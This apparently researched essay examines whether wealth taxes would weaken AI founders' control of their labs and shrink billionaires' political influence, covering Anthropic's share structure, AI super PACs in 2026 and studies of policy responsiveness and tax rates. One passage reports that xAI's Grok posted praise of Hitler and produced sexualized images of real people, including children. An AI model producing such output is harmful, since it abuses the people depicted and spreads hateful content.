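Anthropic's founders would have to lose nearly all their stock before a tax threatened their control. The special share keeps its 50.1% of the vote as long as they together hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had when the company listed, according to Free Press Journal. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock cannot dilute it. Croucher (2026) reports in *California’s Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* that Californian voters rejected the proposed 5% tax on billionaires in November. If it had passed and applied to the founders,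 they would have had to sell less than a tenth of their shares to pay both it and the capital gains tax on the sale. A heavy annual tax might eventually take 98% of their shares, but probably only after decades.

A wealth tax would affect control of OpenAI even less. Altman's wealth comes from other investments, and selling those to pay the tax would not weaken his position at the company.

The objection that a wealth tax would weaken founders' control makes more sense for founders whose votes come only from ordinary shares. Opponents of a 2% wealth tax in France, for example, raised it about the founders of the AI company Mistral. But a government could let founders pay the tax in shares and keep the votes attached to those shares.

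Founders can also separate votes from ownership before they sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors seem willing to accept this. Since 1980, shares in newly listed technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have slightly trailed. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because founders with the most promising companies can demand the best terms.

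Jacobin's *Billionaires Always Want to Maintain Control* (2026) discusses Mark Zuckerberg's deal with Meta in anticipation of the California tax, and concludes that tech leaders value control more than wealth. If so, they would look for other ways to pay the tax before giving up voting power. That should reassure people who want mission-driven founders to stay in charge, but it also makes a wealth tax less likely to limit founders' power.

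### What founders have given up for safety

Anthropic has sometimes accepted a commercial disadvantage. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known company in the industry. Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023.

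The dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons was also costly. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions in early 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which jeopardized a contract worth up to $200 million and business with other military suppliers.

Anthropic's founders did not yet have their special share on either occasion. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the share as the first extra voting power for the company's leaders, meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The founders could reply that they did not need it earlier because Anthropic was private and could choose investors who shared its aims, whereas now anyone can buy its stock.

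In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Mowshowitz thinks the listing documents play down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will adopt the rest of its proposals for slowing AI development only if the whole industry does. The company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI.

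This is a problem for the objection, because super-voting shares protect founders from shareholders but not from competitors or the lab's bills. According to Zinner, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. About $70.7 billion of its commitments were due in the twelve months after September 30. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, enough to cover that year's commitments without any revenue. But whoever held the votes, it could not stop selling its products for much longer than that.

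Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shows that a founder who talks about safety may not act on it. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what AI might do. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted praise of Hitler, and that week xAI released the next version without the safety report that leading labs usually publish. In early 2026, regulators in several countries investigated Grok for producing sexualized images of real people, including children.

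Musk firmly controlled xAI throughout. SpaceX, which he also controls, bought it in February 2026. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that SpaceX, before listing its shares, gave Musk two large stock awards that depend partly on its market value. He therefore has the same reason as other shareholders to want the price to rise, and a much larger sum at stake.

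Outside shareholders can have more reason than founders to be cautious. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company would lose heavily if an AI disaster damaged the whole economy. A founder with $20 billion in one lab would lose too, but stands to gain far more if that lab gets ahead by taking risks. In practice, pension funds rarely press companies to earn less, so founder control may still be the safer choice. But that depends on who the founders are, and the evidence from Anthropic and xAI points in different directions.

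### Protecting the mission without protecting a fortune

A trust or foundation can guard a lab's mission even if nobody connected with it is rich. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed the Trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic could in principle give the Trust the founders' special share as well. The founders could then sell all their stock without giving outside shareholders any more say.

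Anthropic defends the present arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but it does not expect them to stay forever. The special share disappears if the number of founders in the joint company stays below three of the original seven for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover harder. The Trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

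Until then, a handful of people have power that no shareholder can check. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so any four of them can decide. When they agree, they win every general vote. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders resemble Pettit's kindly master, since customers and the public have to hope that they remain well-meaning.

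Handing their votes to a trust would solve only part of this problem. Anthropic's trustees can serve unlimited one-year terms, and they choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls relying on five such people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Trustees have an important advantage over founders because they cannot get rich from their decisions, but voters cannot remove them either.

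A tax exemption for founders would also have to cover people its supporters don't trust. Congress could hardly write a law that spared Dario Amodei and taxed Elon Musk. An exemption for shares that give a founder control would protect Musk and Mark Zuckerberg too. Limiting it to public benefit corporations would not help much, because a company can adopt that status by changing its charter, and xAI would have qualified in its first year. If a regulator judged which labs were really careful, the labs would have a strong reason to lobby the regulator, and the government would have a new way to reward its allies.

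### Why the founders' defenders distrust boards and trusts

People who want founders to keep control can answer that boards and trusts are weaker than they look when they have to act. Their best example is OpenAI in November 2023. The non-profit's board had full legal power over the business, and on November 17 it fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days after his dismissal he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

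An independent review later found that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of the company's products. But if the board could not keep out a chief executive it thought was misleading it, it would probably have struggled to stop him from releasing a dangerous model that made everyone involved richer.

The non-profit also nearly lost control altogether. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. It revised the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The final version kept the non-profit in control but removed limits on investors' profits. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the terms if its structure made it hard to sell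 shares at a good price.

Anthropic's Trust has never faced a comparable test. Before the company went public, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. According to Fortune, ending it would take a supermajority of investors. In early October 2026, loops complained that the agreement setting out the Trust's rules was still not public, so outsiders could not tell how safe the Trust was.

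The founders' special share might strengthen the Trust against investors. If abolishing the Trust required a supermajority of the general vote, investors could not reach one while the founders objected. This is probably the best reason for the founders to keep their votes. But the Trust would then depend on the founders, whom it is partly meant to restrain.

This gives founders little reason to keep their money. Altman had no shares in OpenAI when he defeated its board. He won because employees and investors wanted him to run the company. If boards and trusts are too weak to resist that kind of pressure, a lab may need people who care about its mission and have secure votes, but those people do not have to be rich.

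## How much the very rich shape policy

The argument for taxing wealth to limit political power assumes that great wealth gives its owner such power. Researchers have tested this by comparing government decisions with what richer and poorer people want, surveying the rich, running experiments on congressional offices, and comparing countries. Little of this research covers billionaires, who are too few to show up in ordinary surveys.

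### Whether policy follows the top tenth of earners

The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on whether people favored a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among Americans in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

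When each group was considered separately, its support made a change more likely. Gilens and Page then put both groups and the main interest groups into one statistical model. The coefficient, which measures how much a group's support mattered, was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.03, or practically nothing, for the middle. In this model, a change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favored it, and a 45% chance if four in five did. Several newspapers reported that the US was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not said so.

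The "affluent" in this study are much less rich than billionaires. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that a household needed about $155,000 to reach the 90th income percentile in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn between them. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they found belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but they had no data on those people's views.

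### Counting who wins

Middle-income and affluent people usually agree on policy. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of them and disagreed on the other 185.

| | Government made the change | Government did not |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent in favor, middle opposed | 40 | 67 |
| Middle in favor, affluent opposed | 20 | 58 |

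When affluent and middle-income Americans disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times. Bashir (2015) had already found the same result, with the middle winning 47% of the disagreements. These findings are hard to reconcile with Gilens and Page's statement that the majority generally loses when it disagrees with the rich.

The even split, however, understates the advantage of the affluent, because most proposals fail in Washington and the middle opposed change more often. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted about a third of the proposals each one favored, the middle would have won about 98 disagreements and the affluent about 87. The affluent actually won about 11 more than that, or one every two years.

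The affluent also won on some issues one might not expect. A majority of them supported access to the abortion pill RU-486 and got it, although most middle-income people were opposed. Among the 166 disagreements that Branham and colleagues could classify by ideology, the affluent got 15 conservative policies and 8 liberal ones adopted against the wishes of the middle.

In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to an earlier article by Enns, Gilens argues that how often a group gets what it wants doesn't measure its influence. Middle-income Americans may get many policies they like only because the affluent happen to like them too. Their position would then be similar to that of Pettit's slave with the kindly master. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, accepts that representation by coincidence can be worrying, but disagrees with Gilens about how common it is and what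 it implies.

### Whether the data can reveal influence

Middle-income and affluent Americans agree so often that it is hard to tell which group the government is following. Bashir tried to show by simulation that Gilens and Page's method could miss real influence. He created artificial data in which the middle-income group had more than half as much influence as the affluent, and the method still estimated the middle-income group's influence as near zero in over 20% of trials.

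Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5% of his simulated datasets, and that the middle looked unusually weak in those. When Gilens dropped this filter and another step that distorted the results, the method went wrong in fewer than 1% of trials. This seems to answer Bashir's simulation, but not his count of wins. In a 2016 article on Good Authority, a political science website, Gilens and Page maintained that none of their critics had undermined their central claims.

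Enns raises a more difficult problem with Gilens's earlier work, much of which used only proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Selecting proposals this way can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data. The following invented figures show how, assuming equal numbers of proposals in each row.

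| | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich keener than poor | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Rich keener than poor | 50% | 80% | 55% |
| Poor keener than rich | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Poor keener than rich | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Among both the proposals that the rich liked more and those that the poor liked more, the government adopts proposals more often when more of the poor support them. But when all four rows are combined, it adopts 40% of proposals whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the poor support them, so the poor appear to have no influence.

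Enns found this pattern in the real data. Gilens had estimated a coefficient of 0.02 for the poorest tenth and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns accounted for which group supported each proposal more strongly, the coefficients were 0.33 for the poorest tenth and 0.31 for the affluent.

This does not prove that the poor have influence. In the invented figures, the share adopted also rises with support among the rich, from 25% to 40% to 55%, which is what would happen if the government listened only to them. Enns accepts this. In his own simulations, the corrected method made policy appear to respond to both groups even when only one mattered. He concludes that the data cannot show whether policy ignores people with low or middle incomes. When he compared the public as a whole with organized business interests, both seemed to matter to a similar extent.

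Even after his corrections, proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to become law. Enns doubts that this amounts to power. In 1986, for instance, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor favored a cut in Medicare spending, so making one more likely would have displeased most people in both groups. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discusses the paper with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), thinks the finding sounds close to what people already took from Gilens. Gelman and Enns agree that influence probably rises a great deal between the 90th percentile and the very top, and that these surveys cannot measure that rise.

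All these studies also depend on what pollsters ask. A reader of Gelman's blog suggests that a proposal reaches the national agenda only if some of the richest 1% support it, in which case polls would miss the ideas that the rich had kept off the agenda. Pollsters seldom ask about the wording of a tax exemption or the definition of a regulated AI model, where a well-connected donor might gain the most with the least effort.

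### Germany, the Netherlands and Scandinavia

Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer did similar research on Germany, using more than 700 policy proposals from 1980 to 2013. They found that government decisions followed the opinions of the better-off, while proposals with more support from the poor were no more likely, or even less likely, to be adopted. Ruben Mathisen and co-authors, including Elsässer and Hense, compared Germany with the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. In all four countries, policy was closer to what richer citizens wanted, under both left-wing and right-wing governments.

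These results may have the same statistical problems. Enns lists the study by Mathisen and his co-authors among those that measure influence by the gap between groups' preferences, a method he considers unreliable. Political scientists who studied taxes and benefits instead of opinion polls have also found that fiscal policy in rich democracies mostly serves the middle class's economic interests, and that this has changed little as market incomes have become more unequal.

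If the European findings are right, they weaken the political case for a wealth tax. German and Scandinavian parties get much of their money from the state and spend far less than American candidates, so large donations are unlikely to be the main reason policy follows the preferences of the better-off. A simpler explanation is that most legislators are well-paid graduates who share the views of other well-paid graduates, which a tax on billionaires would not change.

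### What rich people want from government

In 2011, Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright surveyed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area for *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013). Only 17% of them thought the government should redistribute wealth by heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the general public. About a third thought the government should spend whatever is necessary to give every child a good public school, compared with 87% of the public.

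They were also very active in politics. Two-thirds had given money to a campaign or political cause, and a fifth had collected donations from other people. About half had recently contacted a member of Congress or a congressional office. Many who described what they wanted mentioned a fairly narrow economic interest of their own.

Enns uses the survey to show that the affluent people in Gilens's data are a poor proxy for the rich. Across 66 questions, the Chicago group's views had a correlation of 0.67 with the public's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in the pattern of answers. In Gilens's data, the correlation between the middle and the 90th percentile of income is 0.94. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that the very rich differ from everyone else much more than the top tenth do.

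Even these respondents had a median wealth of only $7.5 million, which is below Robeyns's political limit and small by the standards of AI founders. Page, Seawright and Matthew Lacombe therefore studied the 100 richest Americans for *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018). Since billionaires rarely answer surveys, the researchers searched ten years of public statements and records of political giving. Most of the billionaires had said nothing in public about tax policy, and nearly all had said nothing specific about Social Security, the public pension. Yet many had given money to politicians or groups that wanted to cut taxes on the rich. The researchers called this "stealth politics" because voters cannot easily hold people to account for opinions they never express.

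The two studies show that many rich people want different policies than the public does and work to get them, but not how often they succeed.

### What donations buy

In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether political donors get more access to members of Congress and their senior staff. A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. These members had all donated to political campaigns, but the request randomly described them as either local donors or local constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff attended 12.5% of the time when the request described them as donors, compared with 2.4% when it described them as constituents.

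Because the description was assigned at random, nothing else about the visitors can explain the difference. However, the percentages rest on only about a dozen meetings, and the experiment did not test whether a meeting changed anyone's vote. The visitors were ordinary donors, and a billionaire would presumably find it even easier to get a meeting.

In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether companies gain financially when candidates they donated to win office. Luck largely decides very close elections, so they compared the share prices of companies that had given to narrow winners with those of companies that had given to narrow losers. They found no sign that the winners' donors did better.

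A company's political committee may give a candidate only $5,000 per election, which leaves the candidate little to repay, and big companies often give to both parties. The finding is good evidence that routine corporate donations do not buy profitable favors, but much weaker evidence about what someone gets by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one candidate.

### Inequality and the erosion of democracy

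In *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), Eli Rau and Susan Stokes compared many countries to learn why some elected leaders undermine courts, the press and elections. They found that inequality was one of the most reliable predictors of this. Even rich, long-established democracies were at greater risk if they were very unequal. The result held for inequality of wealth as well as income.

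Countries differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot prove that inequality was the cause. Rau and Stokes also explain the link differently from most advocates of a wealth tax. They think inequality makes citizens more polarized and less trusting of institutions, which helps leaders who attack those institutions. If so, the remedy would be to reduce inequality across the whole population. A tax on a few hundred billionaires might shrink their fortunes greatly but leave most voters' grievances unchanged.

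### Elon Musk in 2024 and 2025

Elon Musk is the clearest case of an individual turning a fortune into political power. He spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly through his own super PAC, America PAC. It paid canvassers in the swing states and gave $1 million a day to registered voters there who had signed its petition. After Donald Trump won, Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency, a new office that cut federal staff and programs, until the end of May 2025.

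Nobody knows whether Musk's money changed the result. Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, had more money behind her and still lost all seven swing states. But Musk could benefit whether or not his money decided the election, because he became the winner's most valuable supporter. Tesla's shares rose nearly 15% the day after the vote, while the US stock market rose about 2.5%. Investors evidently expected the company to profit, although some of the rise may have reflected Trump's policies rather than his obligation to Musk.

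The next few months also showed how much Musk's power depended on other people. He and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on the April 2025 election for a seat on Wisconsin's supreme court, and their candidate lost by about ten points. In July, despite Musk's furious campaign against it, Congress passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which ended a subsidy for electric car buyers.

Musk's election spending was roughly 0.1% of his wealth at the time, so a moderate wealth tax would probably not have prevented it.

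### The AI super PACs of 2026

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI industry's money in the 2026 midterm elections. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules on AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Other large donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna Brockman. The other network, Public First, whose main backers include Anthropic, wants stricter rules.

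The AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, puts the whole sector's political spending at hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading the Future began with about $100 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces Leading the Future's strategy to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. The strategy is to build a very large fund, use it to punish a few candidates who favor regulation, and reward friendly ones in both parties.

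The results were poor. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general-election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. On election day, voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

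### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future tried to defeat him, and Public First supported him.

Sources differ on what the groups spent. Stan reports more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, or roughly $23 million together. Sledge, using federal records, reports a combined $21.3 million but does not divide it between the two sides. The gap may come from which groups or payments each source counted. By either figure, this primary accounted for more than a quarter of the $79 million.

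By Stan's figures, Bores's side had almost twice as much money, but he finished second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining an ally. Both networks draw on AI wealth, so the race is a poor test of whether voters can resist that wealth's influence, though it fits Friedman's view that rich people who disagree can check one another.

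Nobody knows how Bores would have fared without the money, so his race alone cannot show its effect. Experiments on American campaigns have found that advertising and canvassing hardly ever change votes in general elections, where most people vote for their party. They can do more in primaries, where voters have no party label to go by. That may be why the networks put $50.7 million into primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

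Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money in safe seats, where the winners would have won anyway, so a high success rate in those races would mean little. Such spending can buy goodwill from someone who will be in Congress for years, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that goodwill gets donors meetings. The attack on Bores could also have worked as a warning. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that sponsoring it might bring $8 million of hostile advertising, and counts of wins and losses leave out bills that nobody introduces. The public's hostility to data centers may have encouraged such bills by making AI companies a popular target.

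### Influence away from elections

Money is easiest to trace in elections, which is also when voters pay the most attention. Political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on technical questions that voters ignore, and often loses once they start to care. The midterms tested the AI industry on a subject voters had come to care about.

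The AI industry has done better elsewhere. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The same month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which technology companies had lobbied against, but only after legislators agreed to weaken it. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. No one can say how much of this the industry's lobbying achieved, since Trump already favored light regulation and the governor may have had her own doubts about the bill.

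American lobbyists have to report who pays them and which bills they work on, but not what they ask for. A billionaire who calls the president on his own behalf doesn't have to report anything. In October 2025, Trump called off a plan to send federal forces to San Francisco and wrote that Jensen Huang and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, were among those who had asked him to. The public learned of those calls because Trump chose to mention them. The midterm totals also leave out other kinds of influence, such as spending on California's Proposition 40 and grants from billionaires' foundations to groups that shape policy.

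According to Sledge, Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, about 0.005% of his present wealth. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it went to elections. Because that gift came from the company and not from a personal fortune, a tax on Amodei's wealth would not have applied to it.

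## What tax rates would shrink the largest fortunes

An annual wealth tax shrinks a fortune only if it takes more each year than the fortune gains. The richest Americans' fortunes have lately grown so fast that most of the rates politicians have proposed would only have slowed their growth.

### The break-even rate

If a fortune earns a yearly return of r and the owner then pays tax on it at a rate of t, it ends the year at (1 + r)(1 − t) times its starting size, so it shrinks only if t is greater than r/(1 + r). This break-even rate is slightly lower than the return because the owner pays tax on the year's gain as well as on the original wealth.

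This break-even rate does not account for the owner's spending. Spending 1% of the fortune each year would lower it by about one percentage point, but for someone with $20 billion that means spending $200 million a year.

The next table shows what would happen over ten years to $20 billion, roughly what each of Anthropic's co-founders has.

| Yearly return | No tax | 2% tax | 8% tax | Break-even rate |
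|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $39 billion | $32 billion | $17 billion | 6.5% |
| 15% | $81 billion | $66 billion | $35 billion | 13% |

After ten years, an 8% annual wealth tax leaves the owner with 43% of what they would otherwise have had, whatever the return. But if the shares return 15% a year, the owner still ends up much richer than at the start.

A return of 15% is plausible. In a letter about a new proposal from Bernie Sanders, Saez and Zucman (2026) cite Forbes figures for the combined wealth of American billionaires, which grew from $3.5 trillion in 2019 to $8.2 trillion at the end of 2025, or about 15% a year. In 2024 it rose by 28%, and a fortune growing that fast would shrink only under a tax above 22%. Some of the increase came from new billionaires, so the typical fortune grew more slowly. Share prices can also fall. Jensen Huang lost a quarter of his wealth in November 2026,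 far more than an 8% tax would take in a year.

A lower rate is enough to keep a fortune from growing faster than other people's incomes. If those incomes grow by g a year, the tax rate needed is (r − g)/(1 + r). According to Saez and Zucman, the wealth of roughly the 400 richest Americans grew by 6.5% a year after inflation from 1982 to 2025, while average family income grew by 1.2%. The formula then gives a rate of 5%, which Sanders now proposes. Such a tax would have kept the gap between billionaires and ordinary families from widening, without narrowing it.

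A one-time 5% tax like California's Proposition 40 has little lasting effect on the size of a fortune, since the owner soon makes up the loss. At a 7% return, someone who started with $20 billion would have $37 billion after ten years instead of $39 billion. A one-time tax would have to take 57% to reduce a fortune as much as ten years of an 8% annual tax.

### What politicians and economists have proposed

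The proposed rates vary widely. The figures in the last column of this table are based on a fortune that earns 7% a year, an owner who spends nothing and avoids no tax, and thresholds that stay fixed.

| Proposal | Top yearly rate | Wealth at which it starts | $20 billion after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zucman's minimum tax | 2% | $100 million | $32 billion |
| Warren, January 2019 | 3% | $1 billion | $29 billion |
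| Sanders, 2026 | 5% | $1 billion | $24 billion |
| Sanders, 2019 | 8% | $10 billion | $19 billion |
| Saez and Zucman's "radical" tax | 10% | $1 billion | $14 billion |
| Piketty | 90% | 10,000 times average wealth | well under $1 billion |

Elizabeth Warren's plan also included a 2% tax on wealth between $50 million and $1 billion. Later in her presidential campaign she raised the top rate to 6%, which would still have let this fortune grow slightly.

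In *Capital and Ideology* (2020), Thomas Piketty proposes a yearly wealth tax, with a rate of 5% for someone with ten times the average wealth, 10% at 100 times the average and 90% at 10,000 times. If average wealth were €200,000, the 90% rate would apply from €2 billion. A fortune earning 7% a year would keep shrinking until it was between €2 million and €20 million, a range that includes Robeyns's political limit. The tax is therefore close to a ceiling on wealth, though fortunes would take a few years to fall that far.

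Sanders's 2019 plan had eight brackets, with rates rising from 1% on wealth above $32 million to 8% on wealth above $10 billion. Because lower rates apply to the first $10 billion, someone with $20 billion would pay about 7% overall. The fortune would shrink until it reached about $12 billion, where the overall rate would fall to the break-even rate of 6.5%. A smaller fortune earning the same return would grow toward $12 billion. At a return of 15%, a fortune of any size would keep growing.

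### What a tax since 1982 would have done

Forbes has published a list of the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982. Saez and Zucman used it to estimate how rich these people would have been in 2018 if various wealth taxes had applied since 1982. They multiplied each fortune by (1 − t), where t is the tax rate, for every year its owner would have paid the tax, and adjusted the thresholds for growth in average wealth.

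| | Actual, 2018 | Warren's tax | Sanders's 2019 tax | "Radical" tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 richest Americans' share of US wealth | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Jeff Bezos | $160 billion | $87 billion | $43 billion | $24 billion |
| Bill Gates | $97 billion | $36 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $61 billion | $44 billion | $29 billion | $21 billion |
| Sergey Brin | $52 billion | $34 billion | $19 billion | $13 billion |

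This group held only 0.9% of wealth in 1982, so its share would have more than doubled even under Warren's tax. The 10% tax would have kept it almost constant.

Gates would have lost far more than Zuckerberg because he would have paid the tax for three decades. Zuckerberg would still have had $21 billion after about ten years of the 10% tax. Many AI fortunes are only a few years old, so a wealth tax would take longest to affect the people whose power advocates worry about most.

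The simulation makes some strong assumptions. It assumes, for example, that Microsoft's share price would follow the same path whether or not Gates paid the tax. It also assumes that owners would cut their spending and giving in proportion to their wealth, and that none of them would evade the tax. Saez and Zucman defend the spending assumption by pointing out that billionaires spend little compared with their wealth.

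Two economists criticized the paper in comments published with it. Wojciech Kopczuk of Columbia University noted that it leaves out changes in behavior, although a study of Denmark's former wealth tax found that rich taxpayers' responses grew over time. N. Gregory Mankiw of Harvard expected the rich to rearrange their assets to avoid the tax, for example by giving money to adult children or speeding up gifts to charity.

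These objections would change the simulation's results in different directions. If owners saved less, their fortunes would shrink faster than in the simulation. If they hid wealth or moved it to relatives they controlled, their recorded fortunes would shrink but their power would stay much the same. In a poll of economists that Saez and Zucman cite, 73% agreed that a well-enforced wealth tax would reduce the concentration of wealth, and 12% disagreed. The exact percentages in the simulation are much less certain than its general result.

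### How little of their wealth billionaires spend on politics

Sergey Brin gave about $102 million to the main committee opposing Proposition 40 (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). Not all of this money went toward fighting the tax, because the committee also spends on other causes, as Hong reported earlier in *Billionaire Sergey Brin is building political infrastructure that will last* (2026).

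Estimates of Brin's wealth vary with Alphabet's share price. In AlterNet's *A billionaire just accidentally delivered the most compelling argument*, former US labor secretary Robert Reich put it at $260 billion to $277 billion. Rogelberg's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin has now spent $100 million* gives a possible tax bill of $13 billion, which at the 5% tax rate also implies a fortune of about $260 billion. Brin's $100 million is about 0.04% of that, or 0.05% of the lower Forbes estimate from December. For a household with $200,000, the smaller percentage would be about $80.

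Other large donors have spent similarly small shares of their wealth. Americans for Tax Fairness (2024), a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, estimated that the top billionaire donor families had given $9.2 million each on average in the 2024 election cycle, or 0.06% of their wealth. Elon Musk, the largest donor, spent roughly 0.1%.

If only the size of their fortunes limited billionaires' political spending, a tax would have to be extremely heavy to reduce it. Suppose Brin would spend up to 1% of his wealth on a political fight he cared about. His fortune would have to fall by 96%, to about $10 billion, before that limit dropped below $102 million. At a 7% return, the 10% tax that Saez and Zucman modeled would take about ninety years to shrink his fortune that much.

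People don't usually spend as much as they can afford. Someone whose fortune halves may cut their donations in half because they think of giving as a share of what they have. Whether a moderate tax would reduce political spending depends mostly on whether billionaires behave like this.

### Whether richer billionaires give more

Bonica and Rosenthal's *Rising Economic Inequality and Campaign Contributions from Very Wealthy Americans* tracked the political donations of people on the Forbes 400 list from 1982 to 2014. It reports that donations had a wealth elasticity of about 1, meaning that a 10% rise in wealth went with a 10% rise in giving. If the same relationship held when wealth fell, a tax that halved a fortune would halve its owner's donations. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same tax would reduce them by only 29%.

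The average combines very different responses from the two parties' donors. Republican donors responded strongly to changes in their wealth, while Democratic donors usually did not give more when they became richer. A wealth tax might therefore cut donations to Republicans much more than donations to Democrats. That would give Republican politicians another reason to oppose the tax and might make it look like an attack on one party's funding.

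These data end in 2014, when Silicon Valley donors mostly favored Democrats. Musk and Brin have since become major Republican donors. The study also covers only campaign donations, so it leaves out lobbying, media companies and think tanks.

Wealth and giving might have risen together for some other reason, such as an owner's business becoming more entangled with the government. Better evidence that money itself matters comes from the 1986 US tax reform, which cut top income tax rates sharply. Larcinese and Parmigiani, in *Income Inequality and Campaign Contributions*, compared small areas of the country and found that the reform caused a spike in donations, mostly from people with the highest incomes. Few of these donors were billionaires, and a tax increase might not reduce donations. But the finding suggests that rich people's giving depends on how much they have, even when they could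 already afford to give more.

Factors other than wealth have done more to raise billionaires' share of political contributions in recent years. Krugman notes that this share rose by 1,700% between 2010 and 2023, while the number of American billionaires rose by 85%. He attributes much of the increase to *Citizens United*, so a tax that cut billionaires' wealth by a third could easily have less effect than the next change in campaign finance rules.

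### Whether smaller donations would mean less influence

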